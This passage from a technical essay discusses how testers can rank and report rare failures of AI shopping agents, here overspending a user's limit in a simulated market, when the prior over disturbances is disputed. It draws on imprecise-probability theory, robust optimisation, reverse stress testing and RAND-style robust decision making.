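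No correction can recover failures that the first prior excluded. If $u$ was zero in the original simulation, there is no stored case of F1, and its ratio would require dividing by zero. Re-scoring for the experts' prior would then give a total of 0.24 per cent instead of 1.24 per cent and leave out the most likely failure. RARETRAP's results have almost the same problem, because a string of 40 tokens from one surrogate would practically never come from another. A tester who changes the surrogate therefore has to run the models again.

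Bishop's ratio is also infinite for code that never ran in the tests. For such code he assumes the worst case, that any fault causes a failure every time the code runs. He can do this because the source code shows which segments the tests left out. A tester of an agent ecosystem has no equivalent list of the behaviours missing from the prior.

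## Searching and reporting when no prior is agreed

A tester can re-score stored failures when a better prior becomes available, but has to run the search and publish results while people still disagree about the prior. Testers can agree to use one distribution only for comparison, search under several priors, or assume the worst prior in a set. They can also report how severity trades off against plausibility, or find a failure, then ask how probable it must be to justify a repair.

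### A reference distribution for comparison

The easiest option is to fix a reference distribution by convention, as Eshra and colleagues did. Testers publish it, run the same search on every agent and compare the results.

The main objection to a conventional reference distribution is that even the comparison between agents can depend on it. Suppose agent A overspends on 1 per cent of ambiguous requests and 10 per cent of misleading offers, while agent B overspends on 5 per cent and 2 per cent. If the reference distribution has 90 per cent ambiguous requests and 10 per cent misleading offers, A fails in 1.9 per cent of cases and B in 4.7 per cent. If the shares are reversed, A fails in 9.1 per cent and B in 2.3 per cent. Testers can reduce this problem by publishing the failure rate for each category, so that readers can apply their own shares.

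### Several priors side by side

A tester can also keep a set of priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee, with each distribution representing one member's opinion. The table treats the three invented priors for the bicycle market as such a set: one based on logs, one on experts and one that emphasizes attackers.

| Failure | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Rank under logs, experts, attackers |
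|---|---|---|---|
| F1: faulty update | 0.10% | 1.00% | 2, 1, 2 |
| F2: two ambiguous requests | 0.04% | 0.25% | 1, 3, 3 |
| F3: misleading offer | 0.05% | 5.00% | 3, 2, 1 |

Which failure ranks first depends on the prior, but F1 never ranks below second and always has a probability of at least 0.1 per cent.

A stricter test accepts a comparison only if it holds under every prior. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, call a choice objectively rational if the decision maker can convince others that it is right, and represent such choices by this unanimity rule. The rule leaves all three failures unranked, because the order of each pair depends on the prior.

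A repair can still be ruled out if it is bad under every prior being considered. Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021), in *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*, compared ways to deal with an invasive species when little data was available. They found that several options that involved draining the water and removing the animals were bad across the whole range of probabilities and values they considered.

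This approach needs one search per prior, or a single search with its results re-scored under the other priors if the first prior covers everything they allow. Its weakness is that the result depends on which priors the tester includes. Adding a prior can break unanimity but never create it, and one prior that gives F1 zero probability would remove F1 from the list of persistent failures. Agreement is also weak evidence if all the priors leave out the same disturbance.

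### The worst case over a set

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin expected utility*, give the mathematical basis for a more cautious rule, which judges each option by its lowest expected payoff under any prior in the set. A tester who applies the same caution to failures would rank them by their highest probability under any of those priors. F3 would then come first, at 5 per cent, although F1 has the highest minimum probability.

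The set need not be a short list. A tester can start from one baseline prior and include every distribution within a chosen relative entropy $r$ of it. Such a set is known as a ball with radius $r$. If the baseline probability of failure is $p$, the worst-case probability $q$ is the solution above $p$ of

$$q\,\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\,\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} = r ,$$

provided $r$ is too small for $q$ to reach 1. For $p = 10^{-4}$ and $r = 0.01$, the solution is $q \approx 3.8 \times 10^{-3}$. The two terms are then about 0.0137 and −0.0037, which add up to 0.01. The worst distribution in the ball makes every failure path 38 times as probable and every other path about 0.4 per cent less probable.

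The probability of every failure path rises by the same factor, so the most likely path stays the same. Taking the worst case separately for each kind of failure doesn't change their order either. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) explains that the worst-case probability of an event over a set of this kind depends only on the event's baseline probability. With a radius of 0.01 around the logs' prior, F2 rises from 0.25 to 1.24 per cent, F1 from 0.10 to 0.82 per cent and F3 from 0.05 to 0.62 per cent. The calculation takes little compute, but it can't show whether the order of failures derived from the logs is wrong.

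These figures also can't be added up, because each comes from a different distribution. Their sum is 2.7 per cent, but the worst-case probability that at least one of the three failures occurs is about 1.6 per cent.

#### Who picks the radius

The radius is hard to choose partly because the same value allows very different changes to common and rare events.

| Radius | Failure with a baseline probability of 0.01% | Clumsy requests with a baseline share of 10% |
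|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | up to 0.08% | up to 11.4% |
| 0.01 | up to 0.38% | up to 14.5% |
| 0.1 | up to 2.3% | up to 25.7% |

A company that sells the agent has an interest in a small radius, and a regulator might prefer a large one. Past changes in the logs offer some guidance. If the share of clumsy requests rose from 10 to 14.5 per cent last year, a radius below 0.01 would exclude a change that has already happened. But 0.01 is only a minimum, since other features of the requests may have changed too.

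A tester can also try several degrees of caution and compare how the resulting decisions perform. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) does this for a decision that depends on uncertain monthly mileage. No rule was best for every possible set of probabilities. A setting of 0.36, on a scale where 0 means no added caution, gave the best worst-case performance. A tester could compare repairs chosen at different radii in the same way, but would still have to decide whether worst-case performance matters more than, for example, average performance.

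#### Failures outside the support

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that a relative-entropy ball contains only distributions that give zero probability wherever the baseline does. If the tester left the instalment update out of the baseline, the ball will not include it at any radius.

The Wasserstein distance avoids this limit. It measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Suppose delivery fees are spread evenly between $0 and $20, and the buyer's agent overspends only if the fee reaches $22. The baseline probability of failure is zero. If fees may change by an average of 30 cents per purchase, the worst distribution takes every fee that was above $18 and raises it to $22. These fees apply to 10 per cent of purchases and rise by an average of $3, which uses up the 30 cents, so the worst-case probability of failure is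 10 per cent.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (2026) uses this principle to calculate the worst-case probability of a failure event as the baseline probability of a neighbourhood around it. This can change how failures rank, because the result depends on how much baseline probability lies close to each one. But the paper's sampling method requires a convex failure event, and a tester would also have to define the distance between two messages, which isn't obvious for an ordinary payment and one in instalments.

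#### Excessive caution

The worst case can also be too pessimistic. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) finds that limits based on Rényi divergences, a family of measures related to relative entropy, are usually tighter than limits based on relative entropy itself when events are sufficiently rare. In the simplest case, the tester assumes that no path is more than five times as probable as in the baseline. A failure with a baseline probability of $10^{-4}$ can then have a probability of at most $5 \times 10^{-4}$. The tester has to justify the factor of five, just as they would have to justify a radius.

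*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) points out that a single disaster can also determine the decision. Suppose a collapse of the market would cost $10 million with repair A and $9.9 million with repair B. In every other case, A leaves losses of $0.1 million and B leaves $2 million. Planners who minimize the worst-case loss would choose B, although it saves only $0.1 million in a collapse and costs $1.9 million more otherwise. Planners often minimize the largest regret instead, where regret is the extra cost of a decision compared with the best one for the same scenario. The largest regret is $0.1 million for A and $1.9 million for B, so they would choose A.

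*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) proposes counting the disturbances needed to cause a failure. This measure is a middle ground between taking averages, which can hide fragile decisions, and assuming an all-powerful adversary. F1 and F3 each require one disturbance, and F2 requires two. The count requires no prior, but it treats a faulty update and a misleading offer as equally serious departures from normal.

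### A curve of severity against plausibility

Adaptive stress testing gives an overspend of $1 the same reward as one of $1,000, so the most likely failure may be trivial. A search for the largest loss, by contrast, tends to find a scenario that is barely credible. Breuer and colleagues describe the difficulty managers face in deciding whether to react to alarming results from a highly implausible scenario. Repeating their search for the worst loss over increasingly large plausible regions produces a curve of severity against plausibility.

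A tester can also trace the curve by setting a minimum loss and looking for the most likely way to reach it. Banks call this reverse stress testing, and *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) defines it in almost the same terms as adaptive stress testing. Suppose F3 costs the user $30, F2 costs $50 and F1 costs $400.

| Prior | Most likely failure of any size | At least $40 over the limit | At least $100 over the limit |
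|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | F2 (0.25%) | F2 (0.25%) | F1 (0.10%) |
| Expert judgement | F1 (1.00%) | F1 (1.00%) | F1 (1.00%) |
| Stress on attackers | F3 (5.00%) | F1 (0.10%) | F1 (0.10%) |

A tester who used only the logs and looked for failures of any size would report F2 and could miss F1, which causes eight times as much loss. The curve includes both. It omits F3 under the logs' prior because F3 is less likely and causes less loss than either F1 or F2.

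The extra work is one search for each level of severity. The logs may contain no examples at the severe end. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* describes a way to extend them by pushing observed cases to more extreme values while keeping the combination of factors that drives large losses. This could turn a series of small late fees into a series of large ones, but it could not produce a different kind of arrangement, such as an instalment plan.

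When there are many failures, the curve can become a long list of near-duplicates. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) keeps the list short by repeatedly adding the scenario that most improves coverage of the candidates. It then gives the severity, plausibility and main drivers of each scenario in a standard format.

The main objection to reporting a curve is that the plausibility axis still needs a prior, so three testers with different priors will produce three different curves. A company also can't tell from a curve where to stop making repairs.

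### Finding the failure first

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND developed robust decision making for deep uncertainty, where analysts don't know, or the people involved can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes ask which actions today will serve long-term interests, instead of what the future will bring. Their method looks for actions that work reasonably well across many plausible futures, often with plans to adapt later.

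#### The Port of Los Angeles

Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, applied the method to a container terminal in Los Angeles. They asked whether the port should spend an extra 1 per cent on its next upgrade to protect the terminal from flooding.

Five quantities had no agreed probabilities, including the speed of any abrupt rise in sea level and the lifetime of the terminal. They chose 500 combinations of these quantities with a Latin hypercube sample, which spreads the cases evenly over each quantity's range. In each case, they averaged the results across 700 equally likely combinations of the quantities whose probabilities were well understood. Protection paid for itself in 173 of the 500 cases.

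A clustering program then searched for a short description of those 173 cases and found three conditions: an early and rapid rise in sea level, a terminal lifetime of more than 50 years, and a marked increase in short-term extremes such as storm surges. Protection was worth its cost in 109 of the 113 cases that met all three conditions.

Only then did Sriver and colleagues ask about probability. If $S_{\text{in}}$ is the average saving when the three conditions hold and $S_{\text{out}}$ is the average saving otherwise, protection pays if their joint probability $P$ satisfies

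$$P\,S_{\text{in}} + (1-P)\,S_{\text{out}} \ge 0 .$$

The threshold was 7 per cent. Two sets of projections gave the sea-level condition probabilities of 14 and 16 per cent, so to reach it the other two conditions would each need a probability of at least about 67 per cent. Sriver and colleagues doubted that they were this likely and concluded that the port could reasonably decline the protection.

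A full probabilistic analysis led to the same recommendation. It put the chance that protection would pay for itself at no more than 16 per cent, even if the terminal lasted 100 years. Protection had paid for itself in 35 per cent of the 500 cases, but that figure is not a probability, because the cases were sampled to explore the possibilities.

The 7 per cent threshold also depends on how the cases are weighted. Sriver and colleagues weighted all cases within each group equally when they calculated the average savings. They note that the threshold would be higher if the cases with the largest savings were less likely than the rest.

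#### Break-even probability in the marketplace

Suppose a faulty update could cost the bicycle market $5 million, and a system that tests every update costs $10,000 a year. If $C$ is the cost of the remedy, $L$ the loss and $e$ the share of such losses that the remedy prevents, the break-even probability is

$$p^{*} = \frac{C}{e\,L} .$$

A remedy that always works is worth buying if the annual probability of the loss is above 0.2 per cent, and one that works half the time is worth buying above 0.4 per cent. Two forecasters who put the probability at 0.5 and 5 per cent disagree by a factor of ten, but the company should buy the remedy that always works on either estimate. If one of them said 0.05 per cent, their disagreement would affect the decision, and the company would have a reason to pay for better evidence.

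The search comes first in this approach, so the tester can use any method that covers a wide range of disturbances. The simulator may need many runs, and someone has to estimate the losses and the costs of repairs. Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues report in *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* that case studies show such methods need not be more costly or complicated than traditional ones. But their paper focuses on climate change, and a simulated market of language models may be much more expensive to run.

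Critics can object that this approach only postpones the difficult judgement until after the search. Somebody still has to judge whether the annual probability is above 1 in 500, and experts have little experience of events that rare. This judgement is easier than giving an exact figure if the estimates all fall on one side of the threshold, but not if they are close to it. A search without a plausibility prior may also return thousands of failures. If each needed its own $10,000 repair, the company would have to make thousands of these judgements.

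### Does a decision require a single probability?

Some decision theorists think a range of probabilities only postpones the choice of a number. If the market's owner cares only about expected costs and declines the $10,000 remedy, the owner is acting as if the annual probability of the loss were below 0.2 per cent. Ordinary decision analysis also uses break-even probabilities. *Decision Flexibility* (2013) describes a host who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of sunshine and plans an outdoor party. Outdoors remains the best choice if the probability is above 67 per cent, the porch is best between 38 and 67 per cent, and indoors is best below 38 per cent.

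A defender of ranges can accept all this and reply that a decision shows only whether the decision-maker's probability is above or below the threshold. Someone who refuses the remedy could put the probability at 0.1 per cent or at one in a billion.

*Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) makes a stronger argument for single numbers. Someone is offered two bets, one straight after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so it can't be rational to refuse both.

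Now suppose she gives rain a probability of between 10 and 80 per cent. Bet A is worth $12.50 to her at 10 per cent and −$5 at 80 per cent, while bet B is worth −$7.50 and $10. Many proposed rules allow her to refuse either bet, so she may refuse both and miss a guaranteed gain. She could avoid this by always using the midpoint, 45 per cent, but Elga replies that she would then bet exactly like someone with a single probability.

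Others think the evidence is sometimes too weak to justify any numerical probability. John Maynard Keynes held that nobody can give a numerical value to every probability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* recounts. The philosopher Mark Kaplan called the demand for exact numbers "the sin of false precision".

An example by Daniel Ellsberg shows that people can treat a known probability differently from an unknown one. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single prior fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the opposite. A set of priors can represent the difference between the known and unknown probabilities, since every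 prior in the set can give red a probability of one third while the probability of blue varies from zero to two thirds.

The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted that a rational person might refuse both of Elga's bets. Bradley and Steele argue against Elga in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. One possible reply is that someone who knows about both bets in advance can judge them together and see that accepting both is better than refusing both.

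Elga's argument that a rational person must have exact probabilities matters less for a published failure report than for someone acting on the report. He allows that two rational people with the same evidence may have different probabilities, so a report for many readers can give a range even if he is right.

Gilboa and colleagues also suggest combining the two positions, using unanimity for conclusions that should convince others and the worst-case rule to complete the ranking when a decision can't wait. They acknowledge that many people consider the worst-case rule too extreme, and discuss using a smaller set of priors for the final decision.

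Keeping a range when in doubt also makes practical sense. Sriver and colleagues point out that treating a deeply uncertain probability as well understood can lead to a plan that fails when the assumption is wrong, whereas the opposite mistake leads to extra simulation and analysis.

### What a failure report should contain

Readers can re-rank a failure only if the report states the assumptions behind its probability. The example below uses invented details to describe F2 under the prior based on the logs.

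| Item | Entry for F2 |
|---|---|
| Failure | The agent pays $50 more than its user's limit after two ambiguous requests |
| Agent and date | Version 3.2, tested in November 2026 |
| Prior and source | 5% of requests are ambiguous, based on 20,000 requests logged in October 2026. A faulty update is in force in 0.1% of purchases, and 0.05% involve a misleading offer |
| Support | Requests in English and payments in full. No instalments and no contact outside the market |
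| Dependence assumptions | The two requests are independent |
| Search method | Adaptive stress testing with 50,000 simulated purchases. The tester has published the reward settings and stored every failure |
| Probability of the path | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ for the exact wording found, if each request has 10,000 equally likely wordings |
| Probability of the mode | 0.25% of purchases |
| Changes that alter the ranking | F1 moves ahead if fewer than 3.2% of requests are ambiguous, or if faulty updates affect more than 0.25% of purchases. F3 moves ahead if misleading offers exceed 0.25% |
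| Break-even probability | Asking the user to confirm the limit costs 4 cents per purchase, so it pays if F2 occurs in more than 0.08% of purchases |

The path and the mode need separate entries because a reader who saw only the path would dismiss a failure that affects one purchase in 400. The search method matters because the choice of algorithm may affect which failure modes a search finds, as Warner and colleagues note. The entry on changes that alter the ranking follows a suggestion in Lempert's *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty* (2014) to examine which combinations of views most affect the order of the options.

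A reader who prefers the experts' prior can use the report without running the simulator. Under that prior, F2 occurs in only 0.04 per cent of purchases, so asking users to confirm the limit costs more than it saves. But if the reader rejects the independence assumption and uses the earlier figure of 1.2 per cent, confirmation saves 15 times what it costs.
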